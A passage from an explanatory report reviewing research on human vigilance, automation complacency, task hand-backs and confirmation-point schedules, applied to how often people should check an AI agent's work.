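wherever it started. With a false-correction rate of 0.5% and the catch and repair rates above, the limit is about 1.1%. Starting from 20 wrong results in 1,000, the first round brings the total down to 15.9, the second to 13.7 and the third to 12.4. By the tenth round the total is 11.0 and has practically stopped moving. With a false-correction rate of 2% the limit is 4.3%, so the same 20 faults grow to 31 after one round and eventually to about 43.

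Real checkers will do worse than this in one way and better in another. Faults that survive one round are harder to catch in the next, which raises the limit. But someone who has accepted a correct row once will probably accept it again, so false corrections may also become rarer.

### When each look is less careful

All this assumes a constant catch rate. If hurried checks lower it far enough, more checks can catch fewer faults in total. The next table uses invented numbers for a file with 100 faults, which one person reads through between 1 and 16 times. It assumes that misses are independent, that the person repairs every fault they catch, and that each reading introduces errors into four correct rows that nobody later repairs.

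| Readings | Catch rate per reading | Faults caught | Right rows spoiled | Faults left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 60 | 4 | 44 |
| 2 | 45% | 70 | 8 | 38 |
| 4 | 30% | 76 | 16 | 40 |
| 8 | 14% | 70 | 32 | 62 |
| 16 | 5% | 56 | 64 | 108 |

The number of faults caught is highest at four readings. The fewest faults remain after two, because each further reading spoils more rows, and after sixteen the file is worse than if nobody had checked it. The number of readings that catches the most faults depends on how quickly attention drops. Doubling the readings catches more faults only if the new catch rate per reading stays above 1 − √(1 − *d*), where *d* is the old rate. This threshold is close to half the old rate when catch rates are low. Going from four readings to eight would have caught more faults if the catch rate had stayed above 16.3%, but in the table it drops to 14%.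 Research on approval prompts and other frequent warnings has measured how fast attention drops in practice.

Swain and Guttmann's estimates for inspection rounds in a nuclear plant contain a peak like this. The inspector walks through the plant without a checklist, looking for anything out of order, such as a valve in the wrong position. They put the chance of noticing a particular deviation on the first round at 10%, partly because the inspector expects everything to be normal and nobody can remember the correct state of hundreds of items. If the same person goes round every day, the chance drops to 5% on the second day, 2.5% on the third, 1% on the fourth and 0.1% on each day after that, because the inspector has seen the valve in the wrong position so often that it has begun to look right. They assume the chance returns to 10% after a week away from the task.

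On these figures, one person who does a round every day finds about 20% of deviations within 30 days. A second daily round would raise this only to 22%. One person who does a round every five days finds about 40%, but with weekly rounds the share falls to about 37% because there are too few of them. Sharing the work helps much more. Five people who take turns doing the daily round find 92% between them, and thirty people who each do one round find 96%.

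These figures are judgements, not measurements. The first-round figure starts from laboratory tests in which people recognised about 25% of words a day after seeing them, and Swain and Guttmann subtracted another 15 percentage points because inspectors expect to find nothing wrong. The results for teams also assume that the inspectors are independent of one another. Plant staff who reviewed the work doubted this, since the night shift may think the day shift has already found any deviations. When Swain and Guttmann assumed moderate dependence for the evening shift and high dependence for the night shift, the share of deviations found by three daily inspectors fell from about 50% to 40%.

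Telling the inspector where to look makes a bigger difference than any of these schedules. Swain and Guttmann raise their estimate of the chance of success on the next round from 10% to 99.9% if a supervisor asks for a check of one particular item. With five spoken requests, the inspector has about a 92% chance of remembering each item and a 66% chance of remembering all five. They write that as the list grows, the request comes to resemble the meaningless instruction "Look at everything!"

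## Laboratory tests of people watching automation

Swain and Guttmann had to guess how often an inspector notices a valve in the wrong position. Psychologists have been measuring something similar since the Second World War, when radar observers on British aircraft kept missing German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. The observers were well trained and had good reason to try, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate the problem.

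### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and report its rare double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in *Workload Transition*, detections fell by about 10% after the first half hour of a two-hour watch, then declined more slowly. Experiments with many other tasks have found the same decline, called the vigilance decrement. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

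A 10% fall is modest, but people can perform poorly without getting worse over time. In several experiments that the chapter describes, people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for hours with little or no decline, but they missed signals throughout.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of this research, reports that Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to pay special attention had no effect. In another early experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. This is some support for checkpoints over continuous monitoring, because people get a break from watching between checks. But the participants had nothing to do in their breaks, whereas an office worker will probably do other work between checks.

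Feedback reduced the decline in people's performance during an 18-minute task in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026). Their ability to tell signals from non-signals fell by 1.09 on a standardised scale without feedback and by 0.40 with it. People who review an agent's work rarely get such feedback, because nobody knows which faults they missed. A manager could provide some by planting a few known faults and telling reviewers which ones they missed.

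A fall in detections can have two causes. The watcher may have become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or may see as well as before but want stronger evidence before reporting anything. Researchers try to separate the two by looking at false alarms, which also fall when a watcher becomes stricter. See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and looked only at the ability to tell signals from non-signals. That ability fell in the great majority of conditions, by an average of about 0.71 standard deviations between the first and last parts of the watch. This figure can't be converted into a percentage of signals missed.

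Earlier reviews attributed most of the decline to watchers becoming stricter, and researchers still disagree about this. Thomson and colleagues argued that many modern tasks produce almost no false alarms to begin with. The false alarm rate can then hardly fall, so a watcher who has only become stricter looks like one who sees less well. Other researchers reanalysed one large data set by a different method and no longer found evidence of a loss of ability. They found lapses instead, in which people failed to respond. Klein and Feltmate accept that some of the measured loss is an artefact but think dismissing all of it goes too far.

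The effect on checking depends on why a reviewer catches fewer faults. A reviewer who starts to need more evidence before flagging a fault will miss more of them, but will also wrongly change fewer correct results. A reviewer whose attention lapses will miss even obvious faults, and a clearer display won't help much.

### Watching a machine that does most of the work

In Mackworth's test the person was the only detector, but people who supervise automation usually have other work to do and a machine that deals with most problems. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this in two experiments with 40 people and a simple flight simulation. An earlier report from the same group, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), described the procedure and gave results for 24 adults.

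Participants had three tasks in separate windows on one screen. In the tracking task, they used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre. In the fuel task, they switched pumps on and off to hold two tanks at a set level, while flow rates changed and pumps occasionally failed. In the third task, they monitored four temperature and pressure gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from its normal position. The automation usually detected the shift, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed a shift, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to see the shift and press a key.

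For one group, the automation's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block (87.5%) for half of these people and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For a second group, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. Each person did four half-hour sessions. The researchers told everyone that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any malfunctions it missed, but also to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks.

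In the first ten minutes the two groups did not differ significantly. In every later block the group with changing reliability did better. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for the group with constant reliability stayed low. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the automation off. The constant-reliability group then improved but never caught up. Its members did no better at the other two tasks, so neglecting the gauges had not helped them there.

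Within the constant-reliability group, people who had seven failures to catch every ten minutes did not do significantly better than people who had two. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that when a machine always behaves the same way, people make up their minds about it early and then stop examining it.

Poor monitoring is easy to overlook while the automation is working. Suppose the automation catches 87.5% of malfunctions, and one person catches 80% of the rest while another catches 30%. Together with the automation, the first person catches 97.5% of all malfunctions and the second catches about 91%. If the automation stops, the totals fall to 80% and 30%.

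In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to monitor. They detected failures very well, whether the automation's reliability changed or stayed constant, so trust in the machine can't be the whole explanation for missed failures. People neglected the gauges when they had other tasks, which the researchers had told them to concentrate on. Someone who monitors an agent while writing a report is in a similar position to participants in the first experiment, while someone who puts the report aside at a checkpoint is closer to those in the second. This seems to be the best argument in these results for planned stops.

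The failures in this simulation came at least every five minutes on average, far more often than in a cockpit. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore let the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. People who had other tasks were less likely to notice the failure than people who only monitored, and a failure late in the session was harder to catch than an early one. Testing each person on a single failure means that measuring a catch rate takes many participants, but the task is much closer to supervising a reliable machine.

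Later work confirms the main finding but complicates the one about reliability. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Eye-tracking studies found that people who missed failures had looked less at the automated part of the screen. Two attempts to solve the problem by moving that part to the centre of the screen failed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that both experts and novices show complacency and that simple practice does not cure it. Researchers have also tried handing the task back to the person for short periods.

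### Rare faults that stay on the screen

A gauge reading or a double step of a pointer soon disappears, but a wrong row in a spreadsheet stays there until the reviewer moves on, as a tumour does in an X-ray image. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied this kind of search by showing people one picture after another and asking whether a target was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports their main result, that people missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

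Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of these misses happened because people pressed "no" almost automatically after a long run of empty pictures and saw the target a moment too late. When they let people correct their last answer, many of the misses disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) responded with a test using pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage, and people still missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Hasty responses therefore seem to explain much of the effect in simple displays, but less of it where the target is hard to find. Letting reviewers reopen the last item they approved is still an easy precaution.

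*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as stubborn and cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, not only in laboratory volunteers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* quotes miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though the difficulty of the images must account for part of those rates.

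Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, among them slower responses and two people searching together. Only inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped people find more rare targets, and this also produced more false alarms. The evidence on pairs is mixed. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a simulated mammogram task in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets than people working alone. It also describes an experiment in which people who each looked for a different type of target missed fewer than people who looked for every type, which supports dividing the work between reviewers.

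These results matter for the checking interval because frequent checks make faults rarer at each check. If one step in a hundred is faulty, as in the earlier example, about one check in five has a fault to find when the person checks every 20 steps, but only one in a hundred does when they check every step. If people become less careful as the share of checks that turn up a fault falls, checking every step would lower the catch rate even for a reviewer who was neither tired nor hurried. But their care may depend instead on the share of rows that are wrong, which is one in a hundred on either schedule. The search experiments can't show which share matters, because each picture was both a single item and a single check.

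### Where attention goes

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people about their thoughts while they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. The researchers attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, a reviewer may miss a faulty row even while looking at it.

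People's minds also wander when they supervise a machine, even one they don't trust. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) had 16 people supervise an autopilot that steered a simulated aircraft around obstacles. In one 50-minute session it steered the wrong way at 27 of 67 groups of obstacles, and in another at only 5. About every two minutes, participants answered a question on a second screen about where their attention had been. They reported thoughts unrelated to the task in 30% of their answers in the first ten minutes and 47% in the last ten.

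Participants trusted the unreliable autopilot less and had to put in more effort with it, but there was no clear difference in how often their minds wandered to unrelated things. With 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a small difference. Participants' minds wandered even though they had to click to acknowledge each of the autopilot's manoeuvres, which suggests that approval prompts may not keep people attentive. The experiment had no group without clicks, so it can't show whether clicking helped a little.

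*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a study in which Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler had professional pilots fly the approach to an airport in a simulator. When more was automated and the system needed no action from them, the pilots thought more about unrelated matters, though they could have been planning ahead. Some also forgot to report their position as instructed.

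Casner and Schooler's 2015 paper, *Vigilance Impossible*, reports that airline pilots missed things when other cockpit duties interrupted their monitoring, and that their minds wandered when nothing interrupted it. Unlike Mackworth's subjects, the pilots did not get steadily worse over a long watch. They often saved their daydreaming for moments when it would do little harm, but if no such moment came, they daydreamed anyway and missed things. A timetable of checks would at least give people periods when they can safely think about something else.

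### Does this happen in real control rooms?

Most participants in these experiments had used the machine for a few hours at most. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to see what happens as a machine takes over more of a job, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out actions. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the machine functioned, but when it failed, they performed worse and knew less about what was going on. Performance and awareness were most likely to suffer when the machine chose actions as well as analysing information, as AI agents routinely do.

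Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find this trade-off when they tested licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear control room. They concluded that results from simple laboratory tasks may not apply to complex work, where operators have years of training and know the plant well. In a reply the same year, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued that the study had used an unsuitable kind of automation, had not measured routine performance and may have had too few operators to detect an effect. They added that the operators' own ratings were partly consistent with the trade-off.

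The reply makes a reasonable point, because a small study that finds no effect is weak evidence that none exists. But the 18 experiments can't show that licensed operators would behave like their participants. The laboratory results may be the better guide to how people supervise AI agents, because many of those people have had no training with the agent and can't predict what it will do.

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 experienced railway signallers in four UK control centres. They watched each signaller for 90 minutes in the late afternoon and noted every five seconds what the signaller was doing. The signallers supervised an automated system that set most of the train routes, and all of them had worked with it for at least five years. The system did not show which route it would set next, so the signallers relied on experience to decide when to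 intervene before it acted.

On average they spent 48% of the time only monitoring, 9% intervening, and 22% in quiet time, when they chatted, read or made tea but never left the desk for as long as three minutes. They sat back in the chair for more than half of their monitoring and tended to sit up between interventions. Balfe and colleagues think this may be a sensible way to save effort for moments when a decision is likely. This resembles Senders and colleagues' suggestion that people look again sooner when the last reading gives them a reason to.

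The share of time signallers spent monitoring ranged from 16% to 73%, although traffic at any one workstation was nearly the same on each visit. Signallers who intervened least reported more trust in the system and a better understanding of it, but those who monitored least did not report more trust than those who monitored most. The links with trust are tentative because the researchers made 57 comparisons, testing 19 questions against three kinds of activity. Nine were significant, when about three would be expected by chance.

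The study did not count faults, so it doesn't show whether the signaller who monitored for 16% of the time missed more than the one who monitored for 73%. It does show that people who supervise automation for a living watch it intermittently, whereas most laboratory participants have to watch continuously. Their monitoring is more like making frequent short checks at times they choose.

### Watching is not the same as checking

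*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, while a radiologist's image stays up until the radiologist moves on. An agent's finished work also stays available. A participant in the flight simulation who looked away for ten seconds could lose the chance to catch a fault, but a reviewer can return to a wrong row later. Watchers also don't know when a signal will come, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect signals faster and more accurately when the signals arrive at regular intervals. At a planned checkpoint, the person knows when to look. For both reasons, catch rates from continuous watching may underestimate how many errors planned checks catch.

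In other ways these tests may be too optimistic. Participants knew exactly what to look for, such as a double step or a pointer out of range. Someone reviewing an agent's work has to recognise mistakes they have never seen before, and sometimes can't be sure that a choice was a mistake. In the flight simulation, participants could correct a fault with a single key press once they noticed it. They never had to find its source or risk making things worse with a bad repair, so the detection rates are almost no evidence of how well people correct errors.

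Hardly any of these experiments vary how often people check. The 30-second interruptions every five minutes come closest, but they were breaks from watching a dial. To measure the effect of the checking interval, researchers would have to give people the same automated job with the same planted faults and change only how often it stops for them to check it.

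## Experiments that hand the task back to the person at intervals

Nobody has run quite that experiment with the flight simulation, but several researchers have come close. They switch the automation off for a while so that the person does its job by hand, then switch it back on and see how well the person monitors it. Adaptive automation is a system that moves work between person and machine during a job. Its designers usually want the machine to take over when the person is busy and return the work when the person is less busy.

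### Ten minutes by hand

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, gave participants three 30-minute sessions with tasks like those in the 1993 complacency experiment, in which automation handled the engine gauges and sometimes failed. In one group, everyone took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people whose monitoring had so far fallen below a set standard did so. Control groups left the gauges to the automation throughout.

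All the groups detected few failures in their first 40 minutes with the automation. After the ten minutes by hand, both groups that had received the gauges back detected significantly more. This gain was measured over the remaining 40 minutes, so it was more than momentary, but the experiment can't show whether it would have lasted a working day.

Improvement in the group selected for poor monitoring is weaker evidence on its own, because people chosen after a bad spell often do better next time anyway. That objection doesn't apply to the group in which everybody took over the task. A fixed schedule is also easier to use in an office, since a manager can't tell which reviewers are missing faults without planting some.

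Ten minutes of manual work is a lot of time to spend on better checking. Suppose it raised the invoice reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 80%. With a check every 20 steps, that would save 4.5 seconds per step, so it would take about 133 steps to recover the ten minutes. At the speeds Zhou and colleagues describe, an agent takes between 45 minutes and two and a quarter hours to do that many. The reviewer would also finish some invoices during the manual work, which shortens the recovery time, but the improvement would still have to last about as long as Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment could measure, or longer, to make up for the time spent.

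### Does the gain hold up?

A later experiment suggests that timing matters. In *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, edited by Scerbo and Mouloua (1999), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn report on 24 pilots who each flew a 60-minute simulation. Tracking was hard for the first and last 20 minutes, as in take-off and landing, and easy in between. One group of eight took over the engine gauges for ten minutes during the easy part and had automatic help with half of the tracking during the hard parts. A second group of eight took over the gauges when tracking was hard and had help when it was easy. The remaining eight had neither.

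The pilots who took the gauges back at a quiet time detected significantly more automation failures than the others, and they kept this advantage into the last 20 minutes, after the automation had resumed. Pilots who took the gauges back at a busy time did no better than those who never took them back.

The successful group also had help with tracking in those last 20 minutes. That alone could have left them more attention for the gauges. To rule this out, the experiment needed a group that took over the gauges at the quiet time but had no help with tracking.

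Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, tested the effect again with 60 people. Four groups took the monitoring task back midway through the experiment, using an old or new version of the simulation software on an old or modern type of screen. A control group never took it back. Taking the task back made no significant difference to the share of failures people detected, although the software version did. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so the result doesn't refute the 1996 finding, but it does make it hard to rely on that finding or plan around a gain of any particular size.

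### Switching every ten minutes

Before these experiments, the US Navy had funded research on a different concern, that people would perform badly each time they took a task back. Parasuraman and colleagues tested 24 non-pilots. The participants did all three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, left one task to the automation for ten minutes, then did all three by hand again. They completed this half-hour cycle four times over two days.

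While the automation handled one task, people did the other two better. For example, they caught 93% of gauge malfunctions when it took over tracking or fuel, up from 86%. But these benefits were statistically reliable only in the first half hour.

Performance did not clearly worsen when people took back the automated task. On average, tracking error was 5.6% lower than before the automated period and reactions to the gauges were 8.4% faster, while the share of malfunctions caught fell from 86.2% to 83.1%. None of these differences was significant. Six of the 24 people had spent the middle ten minutes on an unrelated reaction-time test, so they were returning from an ordinary interruption. In a shorter account of the experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues report no significant difference between these six and the people returning from automation.

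This doesn't show that switching doesn't hurt performance. People were improving with practice, which could have hidden a small drop in the second manual period. Ten-minute averages also hide short lapses, since five seconds of bad tracking after taking over would barely change them.

The Navy experiment provides less evidence about how well people watched the automation. The automation sometimes behaved slightly oddly, for instance by letting the target drift, and participants had to keep a mental count of these oddities. They reported 50% of them in tracking, 40% on the gauges and 25% in fuel management. The overall share reported rose from roughly 30% after the first cycle to nearly 60% after the fourth. Parasuraman and colleagues think it rose because people had learned to expect to be asked about the oddities, though regular spells of manual work may have helped.

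### Switching every few seconds

An adaptive system might switch much faster than this. If it takes over a task when the pilot is overloaded and hands it back when the load drops, the pilot may become overloaded again, and control could keep switching back and forth. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) tested the effects of rapid switching in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*. Six pilots flew nine five-minute trials in which tracking switched between manual and automatic every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, at three levels of difficulty. The pilots managed the fuel and watched the gauges themselves throughout.

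Pilots tracked best with the shortest cycle, although Scallen and colleagues had expected it to be the worst. Tracking was significantly better with it than with the 60-second cycle. Pilots also reported more time pressure and mental effort with the shortest cycle, but these differences were borderline (p = 0.06 and 0.08). Cycle length had no significant effect on fuel management, how fast pilots responded to the gauges or how many deviations they missed.

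Scallen and colleagues also analyzed just the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control, and there the length of the cycle made no difference to tracking. Those 15 seconds are the entire manual spell in the shortest cycle, so the longer cycles must have scored worse overall because tracking deteriorated later in each spell. The overall result therefore reflects how long people can track a moving target before they get sloppy, and it gives little reason to think that frequent switching is good for them.

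Even so, Scallen and colleagues conclude that excessively short cycles are disruptive, and they propose a minimum time before a task can change hands again. The workload ratings and the pilots' comments support this conclusion. Of the five pilots who completed the whole questionnaire, three said they could not track at their best immediately after taking over, and the group found the switching moderately distracting. The evidence from fuel management is weaker. Scallen and colleagues say in their discussion that cycle length affected fuel management just after a switch, but the analysis they report found only a borderline effect of tracking difficulty.

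The experiment gives some support to the tracking result, even with only six pilots, because each pilot flew every condition and served as their own comparison. But an experiment this small would detect only a large effect, so it can't establish that short cycles leave monitoring unharmed. The pilots also always monitored the gauges without automation, so their scores don't show how well people monitor an automated task.

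In a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's collection, Hadley, Prinzel and colleagues describe repeating the three cycles with nine graduate students. The students did the tracking task for ten minutes at each cycle length while counting high tones among low ones. This time the researchers also measured the error five seconds after each return to manual control.

| Length of each spell | Returns to manual in ten minutes | Average tracking error | Error five seconds after a return |
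| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 seconds | about 20 | 10.9 | 23.3 |
| 30 seconds | about 10 | 13.7 | 19.3 |
| 60 seconds | about 5 | 14.0 | 17.8 |

The shortest cycle again had the best average performance, but people made larger errors just after taking the task back, and these errors were significantly larger when they had to take it back more often. Scallen and colleagues may have missed this because they averaged over 15 seconds, long enough for a pilot to recover. The students reported the lowest workload with the 60-second cycle. With the 15-second cycle, their brains' electrical response to the tones was weaker around the switches, which Hadley and colleagues take as a sign of extra load.

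Picking up an agent's half-finished spreadsheet surely takes longer than five seconds, because the person has to remember the job, its rules and what they have already checked, while someone taking back a joystick needs to know only where the target is and which way it is moving. The square-root rule counts this time as part of the fixed cost of a check, so a longer recovery time means checking less often. These experiments confirm that people need time to pick a task back up, but their figures don't apply to office work.

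### Who decides when the work changes hands

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) includes an experiment with 16 people in which software could take over a task from the person instead of handing one back. Participants supervised a drone and a ground robot in five-minute simulated missions, and also had to notice when an icon moved on a map. Halfway through some missions, software took over identifying the drone's targets. In others it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the icon movements by then, and in the rest it never did.

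In the second half of the missions, people noticed 22.6% of movements without the software, 42.9% when it always took over and 57.8% when it took over only if needed. The first difference fits the earlier finding that people miss things because they are busy with other tasks. The rule of stepping in only when someone is struggling can hardly explain the second difference, of 15 percentage points, because almost everyone was struggling. The paper reports that the software stayed off in only 4 of the 64 missions with this rule. In the other 60, participants got the same help at the same moment as when it always took over. Leaving out the people who didn't need the help also made no difference to the results.

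People may also decline to take work back if they have the choice. Kaber and Riley, in another chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's collection, describe a computer that either ordered or suggested switches between manual and automatic control. People who had to obey did the main task better during manual control than people who were free to refuse. Those free to refuse paid more attention to suggestions to automate than to suggestions to take over, probably because they saw no need to take over. If office workers behave the same way, people who think the agent is doing fine will skip optional checkpoints most often.

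### Why doing the task might help people watch it

Ten minutes of manual work could improve monitoring by refreshing people's knowledge of the task, lowering their trust in the machine, or giving them a break from watching. The break is the least convincing explanation for the 1996 result. Participants were, if anything, busier during the manual period, because they still had to watch the same gauges and also had to press a key when one went out of range.

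Lower trust doesn't seem to be a sufficient explanation either. The people who supervised Gouraud and colleagues' unreliable autopilot trusted it less, but there was no clear difference in how often their minds wandered. Renewed knowledge is more plausible, but it doesn't easily explain the results of the pilots who took the gauges back at a busy time. They had just as much reason to remember what a fault looked like, but did no better than pilots who had never handled the gauges. Perhaps they were too busy tracking to learn anything, though with eight pilots in a group, the result could also be due to chance.

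Handing the task back may also improve detection because faults suddenly become common. A person who runs the gauges by hand has to deal with every malfunction, including the many that the automation would have caught. The Navy's version of the task also gave feedback, since the pointer jumped back to the centre after each correct response. These conditions closely resemble the one remedy that worked in Wolfe and colleagues' search experiments, a burst of frequent targets with feedback. That remedy also produced more false alarms, so a test of hand-backs should count false alarms as well as detections.

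None of these experiments separates the explanations properly. One that did would have everyone watch the automation for 40 minutes, then split them into three groups for ten minutes. One group would do the task by hand, one would rest, and one would keep watching while the automation failed often and the screen showed which failures they had caught. Everyone would then watch for the same rare failures and rate their trust in the machine. The answer matters for AI agents because people at a confirmation point make a decision but don't do ten minutes of data entry. If frequent failures with feedback helped as much as manual work, a manager could plant a batch of faulty invoices for reviewers to find instead of having them do the agent's data entry.

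## Experiments with confirmation points in AI agent tasks

Confirming that an agent's work so far is right usually takes seconds, far less than the ten minutes of manual work in the hand-back experiments. Zhou and colleagues worked out where to place confirmation points to finish a task correctly in the least time, then tested the resulting schedules with 48 people.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

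The eight people in the team's pilot mostly dealt with errors the same way. They compared the final screenshot with the result they expected. If the screenshot looked wrong, they went through the history from the start until they found the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there. In 5 of the 40 trials, they missed an error.

Suppose the person has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next checkpoint comes after step *j*. Write *V*(*i*) for the shortest expected time needed to finish the job from step *i*. With the next check at *j*, the expected time is

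confirm + P(no error) · *V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) · [diagnose steps *i* + 1 to *m* + correct + redo steps *m* to *j* + *V*(*m* − 1)],

where the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. The best checkpoint is the *j* that makes this total smallest, and the smallest total is *V*(*i*). If the work is right, the person spends time only on confirming it and the job continues from *j*. If step *m* was the first to go wrong, the verified work ends at *m* − 1, because the redone steps may go wrong again. Correction time doesn't affect where the checkpoints go, since every error needs correcting whenever someone finds it.

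Each value depends on later ones, so the calculation starts at the end of the job, where a check is compulsory. In Zhou and colleagues' example, five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and it takes one unit of time to confirm, to inspect a step or to redo one. After step 4, the only option is to check at the end. That check takes 1 unit, and there is a 15% chance that step 5 has failed, which adds 2 units and returns the agent to step 4. So *V*(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + *V*(4)), or about 1.5. After step 3, the expected time is about 3.1 with an extra check after step 4 and 2.4 without it, so the agent should run to the end.

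For the weaker early steps, the published solution places checks after steps 2 and 3. Under the equation as printed, however, skipping the check after step 3 seems better, so the example is more reliable as an illustration of the method than as a source for the exact answer.

Unlike the square-root rule, this method accounts for a job that ends and for steps that differ in risk. In a simulated 16-step job with four weak steps in the middle, the checkpoints bunched around the weak steps. When confirming took longer towards the end, the later checkpoints were further apart.

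### Time saved with 48 people

Participants supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12 or played Overcooked in 16. The researchers planted errors that real agents had made, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item or picking up a tomato instead of an onion. Each participant did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a review at the end. The error came at the same point both times. A seventh trial had no error, so that people would not expect one every time.

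The checkpoints cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%. The saving was 17.4% for shopping, 15.6% for Overcooked and 7.5% for image editing. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but they added 4.5% when it came late. A late error leaves little work to redo, so the earlier checks mostly wasted time.

Every trial in this comparison contained an error. At the success rates that Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of real runs would have no errors, and checkpoints in those runs would only add time. The average saving in practice would therefore be smaller than 13.5%.

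Much of the time saved was time participants would have spent waiting for the agent. Across both conditions, the agent's work took up 78% of the total time, confirming took 13%, and diagnosis took 9%. Checkpoints reduced the time for redoing steps by 22% and for diagnosis by 17%. Each confirmation was also 38% quicker, because people only had to consider the latest steps. But participants had nothing else to do while the agent worked. Someone who writes a report in the meantime loses less by waiting, and each confirmation interrupts their writing.

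Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints to the end review, and 81% agreed in the survey that checkpoints reduced errors. The study's main outcome was time, and the results don't include the share of planted errors that people caught under each schedule, so they don't show whether checkpoints reduced errors.

No group confirmed every step, either. Zhou and colleagues tested that only in simulation. They placed checkpoints at random, at frequencies from about one per job to one per step, and ran each schedule 5,000 times. Jobs took longer with very few or very many checks than with a moderate number, and the model's schedule was slightly faster than the best random one. But the simulated person never missed an error, so the simulation doesn't cover what happens when frequent checking makes people careless.

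### Fewer checks for better agents

The study used success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step, based on the team's trial runs with the agents of the time. Agents have improved since, and the model's schedule of checks changes quickly as success rates rise. For a 16-step image-editing job, the schedule has people check nearly every step when the success rate is 70% or lower. The number of checks drops fast above 80%, and only the final check remains at 99%.

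The number of checks also depends on the job's length. With the same times (10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one), the square-root rule puts a check about every 12 steps when each step is 99% reliable. A 100-step job would still need about eight checks.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a working system could learn the success rates as it runs, raising its estimate for a step after each success and lowering it after each failure. But if people miss errors, the system would count each missed error as a success, so checks would become less frequent when the checker is poor as well as when the agent is good.

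Letting users decide how often to check can also leave errors uncaught. Participants wanted fewer checks on tasks they considered simple, such as filling a shopping cart, but agents often failed at that task.

### Approving every step

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) comes closest to comparing a check at every step with none at all. In the study, 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, for six simulated everyday tasks. The assistant wrote a plan, then turned each step into an action. Some participants could edit the plan first, and some had to approve each action and could correct or replace it. The table gives the share of tasks carried out correctly when nobody edited the plan.

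| Task | No involvement | Approving every step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Currency exchange | 0% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 78% | 72% |
| Booking a TV repair | 44% | 42% |
| Setting alarms | 95% | 89% |
| Booking flights | 98% | 91% |
| Planning a trip | 6% | 23% |
| Average | 54% | 53% |

On average, approving every step made no difference to accuracy. It helped with the trip task, where the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, but more than three-quarters of the people approving each step still got a wrong result. In an analysis that included people who could edit the plan, the trip was the only task with a statistically clear effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell slightly on tasks that the assistant usually got right, which could be due to chance or to people "correcting" steps that were already right.

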